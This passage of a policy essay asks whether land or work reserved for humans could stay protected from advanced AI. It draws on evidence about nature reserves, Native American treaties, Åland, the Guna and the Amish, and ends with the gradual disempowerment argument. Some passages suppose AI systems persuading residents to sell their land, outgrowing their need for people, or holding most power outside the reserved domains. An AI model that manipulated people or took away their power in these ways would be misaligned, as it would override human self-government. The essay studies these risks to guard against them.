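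According to Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas*, the home page of the official world database, protected areas covered 17.36% of the world's land and inland waters and 9.81% of its seas in August 2026. Including other areas whose management conserves nature raises the totals to 18.45% and 10.03%. Governments have agreed to reach 30% of both by 2030. On the high seas, which no country governs, coverage is only 1.66%, according to the International Union for Conservation of Nature's article *World reaches milestone*. States have mostly reserved places they already controlled, and a human domain outside any guardian's territory would probably be as hard to arrange as a reserve on the high seas.

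### Rock and ice

Conservationists often complain that reserves protect "rock and ice". To test this, Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, divided 147 countries into one-kilometre squares and worked out which features predicted whether a square was in a reserve. Slope was a significant predictor in 132 countries, and in 107 of them reserves tended to be on steeper land. Reserves also tended to be farther from roads in 108 of 134 countries and farther from cities in 107 of 140. The strictest reserves were higher, steeper and more remote than the rest. Some reserves tend to be on low, productive land instead, such as America's wildlife refuges, which protect breeding birds.

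Steep, remote land is cheap, and few people object when a government reserves it. Much of it would have stayed wild without a reserve, so comparing reserves with unprotected land overstates the effect of protection unless the comparison accounts for slope and remoteness.

Suppose half of a country's unprotected forest is on mountains and half is on a plain. Over 20 years, farmers clear 2% of the mountain half and 40% of the plain half, or 21% overall. The country also has two reserves of 100 square kilometres each.

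| | Forest lost in the reserve | Lost from the same area of similar unprotected land | Forest saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain reserve | 1 km² | 2 km² | 1 km² |
| Plain reserve | 25 km² | 40 km² | 15 km² |

The plain reserve saved 15 times as much forest as the mountain reserve, but comparing each with the national average of 21% gives the opposite impression. By that measure, the mountain reserve seems to have saved 20 square kilometres, and the plain reserve seems to have done more harm than good. The mountain reserve looks effective because hardly anyone tried to take the land. This is a selection effect, because the government chose land that was already safe and the law then gets credit for that safety.

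### Reserves compared with similar land

Researchers can reduce the selection effect by matching, or comparing each protected plot with an unprotected one of similar slope, elevation and distance from roads. Andam, Ferraro and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring the effectiveness of protected area networks in reducing deforestation*, did this for Costa Rica's parks between 1960 and 1997. They estimated that about 10% of the protected forest would have been lost without protection, and that the usual methods overstated the amount saved by more than 65%. Protection had a negligible effect on neighbouring land, so farmers did not clear the forest there instead.

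The correction was even larger in a worldwide sample. Joppa and Pfaff (2010), in *Global protected area impacts*, found natural vegetation on 94% of protected land and 78% of unprotected land. Matching reduced this gap from 16 percentage points to 4. Reserves on flat land and near cities had a larger effect than steep and distant ones, as in the invented country above.

Matching can also make reserves look more effective. *Southeast Asian protected areas are effective in conserving forest cover* found that the region's reserves lost about a third as much forest as similar unprotected land between 2000 and 2018. Matching raised the estimated benefit in Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia, which suggests that some governments there had protected forest that others wanted.

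Forests may also give too favourable a picture. In *A global-level assessment of the effectiveness of protected areas*, Geldmann, Manica and colleagues (2019) examined 12,315 reserves of all kinds in 152 countries. They measured human pressure by combining population, farmland and night-time lights. Between 1995 and 2010, pressure on average grew at least as fast inside reserves as on matched land outside. The forest reserves they checked did better than matched land, but in African grasslands farmland spread almost twice as fast inside reserves as outside.

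The reserves that did worst compared with similar unprotected land were remote ones that had little human activity in 1995. Geldmann and colleagues suggest that illegal farming and logging may go unnoticed there, and that creating a reserve can weaken local communities' rights to the land and therefore their authority to keep outsiders away. A remote reserve may therefore need little protection for decades, then have nobody to protect it when settlers arrive.

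Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed effectiveness of global protected areas in resisting habitat loss*, used satellite data fine enough to cover more than 160,000 reserves, most of them smaller than five square kilometres. By 2019, farming, building and forest clearance had altered 5.55% of the total protected area and affected 73% of the reserves. Strict reserves had lost 4% of their habitat and the others 8%, though some of that difference must be because strict reserves are on more remote land. Li and colleagues also estimated the effect of designation itself and found that most kinds of reserve had slowed building, but few had reduced the total area of forest lost.

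Other researchers have measured human activity inside reserves but have not estimated how much there would have been without protection. In 2018 Kendall Jones and colleagues found that about a third of protected land was under intense human pressure. *Potential of different area-based governance mechanisms for achieving Global Biodiversity Framework goals* (Negret, Rincon-Parra and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43.1% of the individual reserves studied had high pressure over more than half their area, but that the average pressure score was 1.00 inside reserves, against 6.06 for the world. Both findings can be true if many small reserves lie near people while a few very large, remote ones make up most of the land. A government can therefore report a large and mostly untouched protected area while many of the reserves most exposed to human activity are under high pressure.

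Reserves can still help. Negret and colleagues estimate that reserves in the Peruvian Amazon prevented about half of the forest loss expected between 2005 and 2021, based on comparison with matched land. *The positive impact of conservation action* pooled 186 studies of conservation measures, including reserves, and found that in two-thirds of cases the measures improved the state of nature or at least slowed its decline. But a human domain that only slowed its own decline would not meet the standard of permanence.

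### Weakened, shrunk and cancelled

A government can also legally weaken, shrink or cancel a reserve. Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, searched legal archives and pooled earlier records. They counted 3,749 such changes in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. Governments removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, equal to 2% to 3% of the land that reserves cover today, and relaxed the rules on another 1.66 million. The true totals are higher, because many countries' legal records are hard to get.

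Where the cause was known, 62% of the changes made way for industry, such as mines, dams, roads and large farms. Another 28% met local people's claims or needs. Some of those were overdue, including the 186 of 269 American cases that came from one 2016 rule allowing Native American tribes to gather plants in national parks. Counting every change as damage therefore overstates the harm.

Only 346 changes cancelled a reserve outright. In 2,705 changes, or 72% of the total, the government kept the boundary but permitted more activity inside it. Legal acts that each affected several reserves accounted for 89% of the changes, so reserves hundreds of miles apart could lose protection at the same time.

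The Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska shows how repeated attempts can eventually overturn a protection. Over 30 years, members of Congress made 114 unsuccessful proposals to allow oil drilling there. In 2017 Congress approved drilling as part of a large tax law. Opponents had to defeat every proposal, since passing one was enough to allow drilling. If each proposal had only a 1% chance of passing, the refuge would have had a 32% chance of surviving all 114.

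The oil companies then showed little interest. An auction of drilling rights in January 2025 drew no bids, and that July Congress ordered four more auctions. The refuge remained undisturbed in those years mainly because the companies had doubts about the oil, as the law gave it very little protection.

Governments sometimes restore protections they have removed. In 2017 President Trump cut two national monuments in Utah, Bears Ears by 85% and Grand Staircase-Escalante by 51%, and in 2021 President Biden restored both. Golden Kroner and colleagues found that governments had reversed 24% of the changes they counted. But restoring protection doesn't bring back forest destroyed by mining. In *Global mining has undermined forest conservation within and beyond protected areas*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that regrowth in reserves between 2001 and 2012 came to only 2.45% of the forest that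 mining had destroyed there.

Ren and colleagues also found that a growing share of the world's forest loss from mining was inside reserves. Protected areas accounted for about 11% of the loss from 2001 to 2020, but about 19% from 2016 to 2020. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because they counted losses only after a reserve's creation and governments were creating new reserves throughout the period. Still, more than three-quarters of the mines that remained active inside reserves were destroying forest at an accelerating rate, which new reserves can't explain.

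### Land and work that AI comes to value

Because of the selection effect, a human domain's first decades without AI are weak evidence that its boundary works. If the island with the ferry port has no AI after 20 years, the inspectors may have kept it out, or nobody may have wanted to run machines on a small, windy island. To find out which, someone would have to check whether similar islands without a ban have AI.

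The same test works for jobs. Imagine a country that reserves both midwifery and the reading of medical scans for humans. Ten years later, every midwife is human, but machines secretly read 30% of the scans. In a neighbouring country with no such laws, machines read 90% of the scans, but every midwife is still human because robots can't yet do the job. Compared with the neighbour, the law on scans has kept 60% of them in human hands, while the midwifery law has had no effect so far, although it looks more successful because nobody has broken it.

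Parks were often put on mountainsides because there was little other demand for the land. Lawmakers choosing what to reserve for humans will face a similar temptation. A society gives up little by reserving land that machines don't need or work they can't do, and politicians can still announce the total amount reserved. A domain chosen this way might be safe for a long time, but only until demand for that land or work changed.

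The land most useful to AI may differ from the land people have wanted. Many parks are in deserts and cold, rocky places partly because farmers avoid them. Machines don't need soil, so a desert might be more useful to them for its sunlight, a cold coast for cooling, or a mountain for its ore, and a fertile valley might at first be easier to spare. A human domain on "rock and ice" could therefore occupy land that is useful to AI.

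The safety of a reserved human domain could also depend on how much room is left for humans outside it. Buřivalová, Hart and colleagues (2021), in *Early warning sign of forest loss in protected areas*, studied 7,632 strict reserves and the land within five kilometres of them. They estimated how much forest a medium-sized African reserve threatened by small farmers would lose if 10% of the forest around it disappeared over 18 years. The reserve would lose at most 1.1% of its own forest if forest had covered more than 90% of the surroundings at the start, but between 3.0% and 6.9% if it had covered only 20%.

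Buřivalová and colleagues warn against reading this correlation as cause and effect. One explanation they offer is that farmers enter the reserve when they run out of other land. If that is right, an outside economy that doubles every year or two could grow through many doublings without encroaching on a human domain, then encroach suddenly once it had used up the alternatives.

The legal record suggests that pressure on a human domain would lead to exceptions. A parliament that would never abolish the domain might permit one mine, then a road to the mine, then an AI system to manage the traffic. Each exception could be approved on its merits without changing the domain's boundaries. Golden Kroner and colleagues recommend that lawmakers debate cuts to reserves separately from other business and obtain several parties' approval. A human domain could adopt both rules, which would at least keep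 its repeal out of unrelated legislation, such as a tax bill. Putting every domain under one statute would be unwise, since a single amendment could then weaken them all.

### How far people resemble wildlife

The comparison is weak in an obvious way because wildlife can't negotiate, vote, make law or appeal to values it shares with the people who mine its habitat. The residents of a human domain could do all of these. They would also notice an intrusion the day it began, whereas a ranger might not find signs of one for months. If Geldmann and colleagues are right that reserves suffer when local people lose their authority over the land, a domain whose residents keep that authority has an advantage that many parks gave up at the start.

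But residents who can negotiate can also be persuaded to accept a bad deal. Tegmark's superintelligent persuaders might convince them to sell their land or to believe that the boundary is out of date, a risk that wildlife in a protected area doesn't face.

The other main difference favours wildlife, because people protect nature partly out of need, and advanced AI may not need people. A commenter on *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* says local people are often easily persuaded by the prospect of tourism, while the benefits of clean air are usually too diffuse to persuade decision-makers. According to the commenter, valuing a place for its own sake can work if others accept that it is sacred. The commenter also thinks people underrate possible future uses as a reason for conservation.

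AI systems would have little use for tourism and none for clean air. They might still value people for their own sake or keep people around in case they prove useful, but neither motive requires humans to stay in charge.

People's dependence on nature has protected it less than one might expect. They depend on forests in general but hardly ever on one particular forest, so each mine or farm can go ahead without endangering whoever approves it. They have also protected canyons and glaciers that they could easily live without. Reserves have had defenders within the stronger party, which a human domain might lack. Conservationists are human, so they can vote, sue the government and buy land. If AI systems held most of the power outside a human domain, the domain would need some of them to defend it against the others.

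The selection effect applies despite all these differences, because it arises from comparing what is inside a boundary with what is outside, whether the boundary protects elk, islanders or midwives. The bias towards unwanted land probably carries over too, because a guardian loses least by giving away what it doesn't need, and residents with little leverage would struggle to get anything better. The tendency to weaken protection when resources become valuable should also carry over, since it comes from what the stronger party wants and not from anything about the animals.

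The gap of 4 percentage points and the loss of 2% to 3% of protected land do not apply directly to reserved human domains, because they reflect human governments, human budgets and a world economy that grew by a few per cent a year. Results could be worse in a faster-growing economy, and much better under a guardian that never tired or took bribes.

A nature reserve succeeds if its forest is still standing and its animals are alive. Even a perfect record of such success wouldn't show whether a protected people would go on governing themselves, because the animals in a reserve never governed it.

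## Lessons from self-governing peoples and communities

Unlike animals in a nature reserve, many peoples have governed themselves beside a much stronger neighbour. The United States alone recognises more than 570 Native nations, many of which run their own courts, schools and police. Native nations governed the continent before the United States existed, and a reservation is land that a nation kept or received in exchange for leaving somewhere else, not land given as a favour. Their disputes are still in court, and their history includes a long record of what a stronger party does after promising to leave a territory alone.

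### Treaties and removal in the United States

The United States ratified about 370 treaties with Native nations before Congress stopped making them in 1871. In 1832 the Creek, who now usually call themselves the Muscogee, gave up all their land east of the Mississippi for new land in the West. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the government promised them fixed borders, and legal title for as long as they existed as a nation and lived there. A treaty of 1856 added that no state or territory would ever include their land, but Oklahoma, which became a state in 1907, includes all of it.

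In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. Soldiers drove the Cherokee west in 1838, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 people died, roughly a quarter of the nation.

The Lakota's 1868 treaty with the United States reserved the Black Hills for them and required three-quarters of the adult men to sign any agreement giving up land. An army expedition found gold there in 1874. Two years later Congress cut off the Lakota's food rations to force them to give up the hills. Only about 10% of the men signed, but Congress took the hills anyway. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of just over $100 million. The Sioux nations have refused the money, which has since grown to more than $2 billion, because they want the land back.

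### A veto that Congress could ignore

The Kiowa and Comanche had the same three-quarters rule in their 1867 treaty, which gave them a reservation in what is now Oklahoma. The Apache joined them there. The facts of *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, a 1903 U.S. Supreme Court case, show how the rule failed.

In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to break up the reservation. The government's agent there certified that it had 562 adult men, so 422 signatures would have been enough. But a payment roll from a few months later listed 639 men aged 21 or over, which left the agreement 23 signatures short. The agreement also gave land to several named "friends" of the tribes, including the agent who had certified the count, though Congress later removed that gift.

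The tribes said the interpreters had promised them $2.50 an acre, but they were to get $2 million for about 2.15 million acres, or 93 cents an acre. In 1899 a council of 571 men asked Congress not to go ahead with the sale. Congress approved it the next year, in a section of a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho. Settlers could claim the land from August 1901.

Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued and lost. The Court reasoned that the tribes were "wards of the nation", that the duty to protect them gave Congress power over their property, and that a treaty couldn't take this power away. It declined to rule on the alleged fraud or the missing signatures, holding that these matters were for Congress alone. It presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and called the taking "a mere change in the form of investment".

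The guardian thus used its duty to protect the tribes as authority to take their land. The Kiowa lost more than 90% of their land between 1887 and 1934, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025). In 1955 a federal commission awarded the three tribes $2 million for land taken illegally. A human domain would be similarly vulnerable if its guardian alone could decide what protecting the residents required.

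### From shared land to private plots

The Kiowa agreement followed a national policy called allotment. Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, it worked like this:

1. The president picked a reservation, and officials surveyed it.
2. Each person or family received a plot, usually of 40 to 160 acres.
3. The government held the title in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't sell.
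4. The government could buy whatever land was left over and sell it to settlers.

The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* reports that Native land fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. The reference publisher EBSCO gives 52 million for 1934, which fits the loss of more than 86 million acres reported in the National Library of Medicine's timeline entry *1887*. So Native nations lost between 62% and 65% of their land in 47 years. Much of the loss had occurred by 1920, when Native land totaled 72.7 million acres, of which white people were leasing 17.6 million, according to a history from OSPI (2023), Washington state's education office.

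Tribes lost about 60 million acres as "surplus", often the most productive land on a reservation. Individual owners lost another 27 million after Congress weakened the 25-year trust on their plots. From 1902 heirs could sell inherited plots, and the law allowed a single heir to demand the sale of the whole plot. From 1906 an official could declare an owner "competent" without asking or even telling them, which ended the trust and made the plot taxable. Some owners learned that they owed tax only when the county auctioned their land.

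| How nations lost land | Example | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Soldiers remove the Cherokee in 1838 | A court ruling that the president did not enforce |
| Changed law | Congress opens the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache reservation in 1900 | A rule requiring three-quarters of adult men to sign |
| Sale | Owners with no other income sell their plots | A 25-year ban on selling, which Congress weakened |

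Changes in the law accounted for most of the acreage lost in these years. They also made the later sales possible, because nobody could sell private plots until Congress had created them. Each owner then faced the same choice as the farmers in the valley who lose by selling separately, but many of these owners were also poor.

Greed explains only part of this. According to the historian Francis Paul Prucha, quoted by OSPI, eastern humanitarians, rather than westerners who wanted the land, pushed the Dawes Act through Congress. Many believed that private farms would rescue Native people from poverty. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation says that supporters also wanted the land opened to settlers, railways and mines. Both accounts can be true, and the humanitarians may have been the more dangerous group, because people who think they are helping don't think they need anyone's consent. A guardian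 of a human domain could likewise become convinced that the residents would be happier with AI.

### Self-government since 1934

Congress ended allotment in 1934 and encouraged tribal governments, then reversed itself in the 1950s and withdrew recognition from more than 100 tribes. Since 1975 tribes have been able to take over federal programmes such as schools and clinics. Many also opened casinos, which they could do because state bans on gambling did not fully apply on their land. The casinos brought in about $44 billion in the 2024 financial year, but this revenue was very unevenly shared.

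Land has brought Native people less income. The government holds 66 million acres in trust for tribes and individuals, according to the Native Lands Advocacy Project's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations*. But on the 75 reservations covered by a 2017 farm census, non-Native people received 87% of the farm revenue.

In 2020 the Muscogee (Creek) won back part of what they had been promised. Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole citizen, argued that Oklahoma couldn't try him for sexual offences because he had committed them on the Creek reservation. By 5 votes to 4, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the reservation, which includes most of Tulsa, still existed. Much of the land now belonged to outsiders, but only Congress can end a reservation, and it had never clearly done so. The Court also cited *Lone Wolf* for Congress's power to break treaties, so although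 neither Oklahoma nor neglect can end the reservation, a majority in Congress still can.

Other tribes in eastern Oklahoma soon gained the same recognition, and their courts took on more work. KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026) reports that the Choctaw courts' caseload grew elevenfold.

The Court narrowed the victory within two years. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta*, also decided 5 to 4, it let states prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations unless Congress says otherwise. *In 5-4 ruling, court dramatically expands the power of states to prosecute* (Fletcher, 2022) describes this as reversing an old presumption that states needed Congress's permission. Fletcher, a law professor and a citizen of the Grand Traverse Band of Ottawa and Chippewa Indians, calls the ruling's potential to disrupt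 criminal justice on reservations "massive". The treaties had not changed between the two rulings, but one justice had died and been replaced.

Oklahoma has also kept its power to tax the income of tribal citizens who live and work on their reservation. In July 2025 the Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee citizen who did both (Native News Online, *Oklahoma Supreme Court Rules Muscogee Citizen Must Pay State Income Taxes*). The US Supreme Court declined to hear her case in April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Skips Case Over Oklahoma Tax on Tribal Citizen*, 2026). The tax affects about 200,000 tribal citizens and raises about $73 million a year, or $365 each, by the figures in Bloomberg Government's *High Court Pass on Oklahoma Tribal Tax Case Has Limited Impact*.

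More disputes followed that autumn. The Pawnee Nation lost a challenge to federal environmental authority over tribal land (Wild, 2026, *Court Upholds Environmental Protection Agency's Authority Over Tribal Lands in Oklahoma*). In November an appeals court heard a case on whether the Osage reservation still exists (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*). The Muscogee argued before the same court that they have the right to try citizens of other tribes (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court questions Tulsa DA over non-Muscogee jurisdiction*). Most of these disputes concern who holds power on a reservation and don't affect its borders. A human domain could likewise keep its borders but gradually lose control of its courts, taxes and rivers to outsiders through a series of court rulings.

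### Åland's veto

Åland is a Swedish-speaking archipelago of about 30,000 people between Sweden and Finland. When Finland became independent in 1917, most of the islanders wanted to join Sweden. In 1921, the League of Nations let Finland keep the islands but required it to protect the islanders' language, customs and ownership of land. Ten countries also signed a treaty to keep the islands free of troops and fortifications. Åland has remained autonomous for 80 years since the League, its first guarantor, dissolved in 1946.

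Åland's current Autonomy Act requires the parliaments of Finland and Åland to agree to any change, according to the translation on Finlex, Finland's legal database. Finland's parliament must follow its procedure for amending the constitution, and Åland's must approve the change by two-thirds of the votes cast. To buy land in Åland, a person generally needs a local right of domicile, which newcomers can get after five years if they are Finnish citizens and speak Swedish.

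Åland also has money that a minister in Helsinki can't easily withhold. It receives a fixed share of most state revenue, currently 0.47%, and gets back the income and corporation taxes that the state collects in Åland. Its ferries earn more by selling tax-free goods, which they may do because Åland is outside the European Union's VAT area.

Events in 2026 tested the veto. Finland and Åland had spent years on a new Autonomy Act, but the reform collapsed. In *Lantrådet* (Smeds, 2026), Åland's premier, Katrin Sjögren, calls this a hard blow. *Efter haveriet* (Henriksson, 2026) reports that the Finnish government then pursued only the changes it wanted for national security, while Åland objected that important parts were missing.

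In November the Finnish government proposed letting the defence ministry expropriate property in Åland for security reasons. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *Finland wants to be able to redeem properties in Åland* (2026), each expropriation would need the consent of Åland's government, and the amendment needs the approval of Åland's parliament. Ministers probably included the consent rule because they need that approval. Åland's parliament can block changes that would make the law worse for the islanders, but it can't use its veto to improve the law.

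Åland is also valuable to outsiders. The islands' government points out in *Utrikes- och säkerhetspolitiska redogörelsen* (Ålands landskapsregering, 2026), a letter to the foreign ministry, that whoever holds Åland can control shipping and aircraft in the Baltic. This may have helped the islanders, because each power around the Baltic had reason to keep the others out. A human domain could benefit in the same way if it lay between rival AI-run states that would each rather have humans there than the other side.

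### Guna Yala

The Guna live on small islands and a strip of Panama's Caribbean coast. In the early twentieth century Panama sent police to the islands to suppress Guna dress and ceremonies. In February 1925 the Guna attacked the police posts and declared independence. An American warship arrived, and an American diplomat helped negotiate a peace. Under its terms, the Guna accepted Panamanian sovereignty and Panama promised to respect their customs.

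Panama created a self-governing territory for the Guna by law in 1938 and recognised its institutions in 1953. Each community meets regularly under its own leaders and sends delegates to a General Congress. The Guna own the land collectively, so no family can sell its part to an outsider. When a road brought settlers towards the territory's border in the 1970s, the Guna created a forest reserve along the border and patrolled it themselves.

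The Guna have traded with outsiders throughout. Colombian boats buy their coconuts, and tourists come for the islands and for molas, the layered textiles that Guna women sew. Since conflicts with foreign hotel owners, the General Congress has allowed only Guna to own tourist businesses. The islands have therefore become more valuable to outsiders, but outsiders have not taken them over.

Self-government has not protected the Guna from rising seas. In June 2024 about 300 families began moving from the crowded island of Gardi Sugdub to a new settlement on the mainland because their homes kept flooding. They could stay in Guna territory only because it included the coast as well as the islands. A human domain could also need spare land if the outside economy changed the climate or poisoned the water.

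### Brazil's Indigenous lands

Brazil's 1988 constitution recognises Indigenous peoples' "original rights" to the land they traditionally occupy. The state owns the land, and Indigenous peoples have permanent possession and exclusive use of most of its resources. Indigenous lands cover about 13% of the country. To gain full legal protection, a territory must pass through several stages, including a study by the Indigenous affairs agency, a declaration by the justice minister and a decree from the president.

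In *Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020), Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi tested whether the president's decree, the last step in granting a territory full title, affects deforestation. They used satellite data from 1982 to 2016 to compare forest just inside territories' borders with forest just outside, before and after the decree. Land on the two sides of a border is usually similar, so this comparison reduces the selection effect that makes remote reserves look successful. They found significantly lower deforestation inside territories with full title, but no such effect in territories still waiting for the decree.

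This is some of the best evidence that legal title has an effect beyond recording who already lives there. But it measures tree cover near borders, which is weak evidence of whether the people inside governed themselves. Title also depends on final approval by Brazil's president, and Jair Bolsonaro approved no new Indigenous land in his four years in office.

Full title didn't stop gold miners either, because it depended on a president willing to enforce it. The Yanomami, who live on both sides of the border with Venezuela, got their decree in 1992. When gold prices rose and enforcement weakened, miners came in by river and air, bringing guns, malaria and mercury. Hutukara, a Yanomami association, reported that the area damaged by mining grew by 46% in 2021. The government declared a health emergency in January 2023 and sent forces to remove the miners.

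### Peoples who avoid contact

Some peoples refuse almost all dealings with outsiders. In an October 2025 report, the campaign group Survival International counted at least 196 of them in ten countries, mostly in the Amazon. It said logging threatened nearly 65% of them, mining about 40% and large-scale farming about 20%. It warned that half could be wiped out within ten years if governments and companies did nothing. Nobody can count people in hiding accurately, and a campaign group has reason to stress the danger, but the danger is real. Peru's Nahua lost about half their people to disease after loggers reached them in the 1980s.

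The word "uncontacted" is misleading, since many peoples described this way know about outsiders and avoid them because of past massacres. Their Indigenous neighbours often do much of the work of protecting them. In Brazil's Javari Valley, which has more uncontacted groups than anywhere else, the local Indigenous organisation Univaja sends its own patrols to look for poachers and illegal miners.

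The Sentinelese, of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, have the strictest boundary. India bans anyone from approaching, and the islanders shoot arrows at people who land. They killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018. In March 2025 Indian police arrested another American who had landed there. India used to send expeditions with gifts of coconuts but stopped regular visits in the 1990s.

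The arrangement resembles a human domain whose guardian keeps out intruders and leaves everything else to the residents. But the Sentinelese never agreed to it, and they can't appeal if India changes its policy. Their island also has no harbour of commercial interest, unlike Great Nicobar, which is hundreds of kilometres south and close to a major shipping route. The Indian government has approved a container port, an airport and a new town there, although the island's forest is home to the Shompen, a small people who mostly avoid outsiders.

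### How the Amish choose their technology

The Amish are Christians who came to America from Europe in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They have no reserved territory or treaty. They buy farms on the open market and live among neighbours who use whatever technology they like.

Each Amish church district, usually 20 to 40 families, decides its own rules. Twice a year, before communion, members meet to reaffirm the *Ordnung*, a mostly unwritten code of conduct. If they seriously disagree, the district may put off communion until they settle the matter. Often someone starts using a new device before there is a rule about it. Others watch how it affects families and visiting, and the leaders then tolerate it or ask the person to stop.

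The rules usually follow from that concern, though they look inconsistent to outsiders. In many districts a family may share a telephone in a shed but not have one in the kitchen, where calls could replace visits. Members may pay someone to drive them but not own a car, which would make it easy to live far apart. A workshop may run its tools on compressed air but not on electricity from the public grid.

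Outsiders' demands have forced some changes. The sociologist Donald Kraybill describes how dairies in the 1960s began to insist that farmers cool milk in refrigerated tanks. Amish bishops in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, accepted the tanks if diesel engines powered them, but refused to let trucks collect milk on Sundays. Dairies that wanted the milk agreed. Farming has since become too expensive for many families, so they build furniture, sheds and houses for outsiders instead.

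The Amish have grown much faster than the population around them, from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 411,000 in 2025, according to the Young Center at Elizabethtown College. That is about 3.4% a year. Families commonly have six or more children, and around 85% of young people choose baptism. If each couple has six children and one in seven of those children leaves, the next generation is still about two and a half times as large.

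The Amish have also won exemptions from general laws. In 1961 tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer who refused to pay into Social Security, the federal pension system. Newspapers across the country took Byler's side, and in 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from the program. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin couldn't make Amish children attend school after the eighth grade, at about 14.

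Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because only one of the children had told the court what she wanted. A teenager who leaves school at 14 may struggle to earn a living elsewhere, so an exemption that preserves the community also makes it harder to leave. People who leave before baptism can usually stay in touch with their families, while those who leave afterwards face shunning.

The example of the Amish makes a ban on technology seem more feasible, but neighbours can easily notice a banned tractor. A phone in a pocket is already much harder to police, and the use of AI advice is even less visible. The Amish also rely on the outside economy for hospitals, customers and roads, and on a state that protects them without requiring them to serve in its army.

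### Conditions that recur

These cases share a few conditions to different degrees. The table entry for the three tribes describes their position before Congress opened their reservation in 1900.

| | Legal title | Veto over change | Outside allies | Value to outsiders | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiowa, Comanche and Apache | By treaty | Congress overrode it | Few | High | Little |
| Åland | Yes | Yes | Several states | High | Yes |
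| Guna Yala | Collective | Strong in practice | United States in 1925 | Rising | Yes |
| Yanomami | Permanent use | Weak | Campaigners, some governments | High | Little |
| Sentinelese | Reserve under Indian law | None | Indian state | Low | Not needed |
| Amish | Private ownership | Some exemptions | Courts, public opinion | Ordinary farmland | Yes |

Legal title to land helps most when individuals can't sell to outsiders. The Guna and the Yanomami hold land collectively, and Åland restricts who may buy. The Amish are the exception because each family owns its farm. However, they have enough income and mutual help to keep buying more land.

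How well a veto protects the weaker party depends on the stronger party's reasons for respecting it. The Kiowa's three-quarters rule set a higher threshold than Åland's two-thirds rule, yet Congress overrode it with an ordinary law, and US courts upheld that law. To override Åland's veto, Finland would have to violate its own entrenched law in view of Sweden and the rest of Europe.

Living on land that outsiders don't value has protected people only until outsiders found a reason to want it, as they did when miners found gold in the Black Hills. Income seems to be a more dependable protection, and several of these communities earn it from being different. Tribes run casinos that state law would forbid elsewhere, Åland's ferries sell tax-free goods, and tourists pay to visit the Guna. A human domain could try to sell what outsiders can't get under their own rules, as long as AI systems or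 the people living among them want it.

Six well-known cases can't establish which of these conditions matters most. They also leave out peoples who did not survive to be studied. The Great Andamanese, who live in the same archipelago as the Sentinelese, numbered several thousand when the British settled there in 1858, and about 50 remain.

### When the stronger neighbour is not human

In all of these cases the stronger party was human, and that often helped. Americans who had never met Valentine Byler understood what losing horses meant to a farmer. Judges sometimes ruled against their own government because they thought a promise should count. But shame also failed often, as it did for the Cherokee, and it tended to work best where the stronger party had little to lose by giving way. An AI system might feel no shame, or its makers might have trained it to take promises more seriously than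 Congress did.

Mutual need mattered at least as much. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes how French and Native people around the Great Lakes accommodated each other for generations because neither could do without the other. Europeans wanted furs and military allies. After the War of 1812, the United States no longer needed Native allies against Britain, and its terms became much harsher. Advanced AI could outgrow its need for people faster. It might depend on human technicians, customers or legal permission at first, then find ways to do without all of them.

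Time is another difference. The Muscogee waited 113 years after Oklahoma became a state for a court to confirm that their reservation still existed. They could use the ruling because they had kept a government and the old treaties were still part of American law. If the economy outside a human domain doubled every year or two, people who won a case to restore the domain after 113 years might have nothing left to recover.

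People still write the laws, own the data centres and decide what AI systems learn, so they could build in protections before they become the weaker party. Most Native nations lacked that advantage when they signed their treaties in the nineteenth century. But some Native nations were once the stronger party too. The first English colonists in Virginia and Massachusetts depended on their Native neighbours for food, and the agreements the colonists made in those years did not restrain their grandchildren.

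## The gradual disempowerment argument against reserved domains

The hungry colonists made promises that their grandchildren, who could feed themselves, had less reason to keep. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four colleagues published in January 2025, applies similar reasoning to the whole modern world. Markets, governments and cultures have treated people fairly well partly because they needed people to function, and AI could end that need. If this is right, a human domain might keep every machine out for centuries while its residents lost all influence over what happened to them.

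### Why institutions have served people

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though often badly and never automatically.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. AI can replace people as workers, officials, soldiers, artists and companions, and whoever refuses to replace them loses to rivals who do.
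4. Once the systems need people less, people have less power to steer them.
5. The systems then drift away from what people want, and drift in one spreads to the others. A company that no longer needs human workers can spend its profits on changing the law.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and they have no way back.

The blogger thezvi stresses in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that humans could gradually lose power even if AIs understand and obey every instruction and never conspire with one another.

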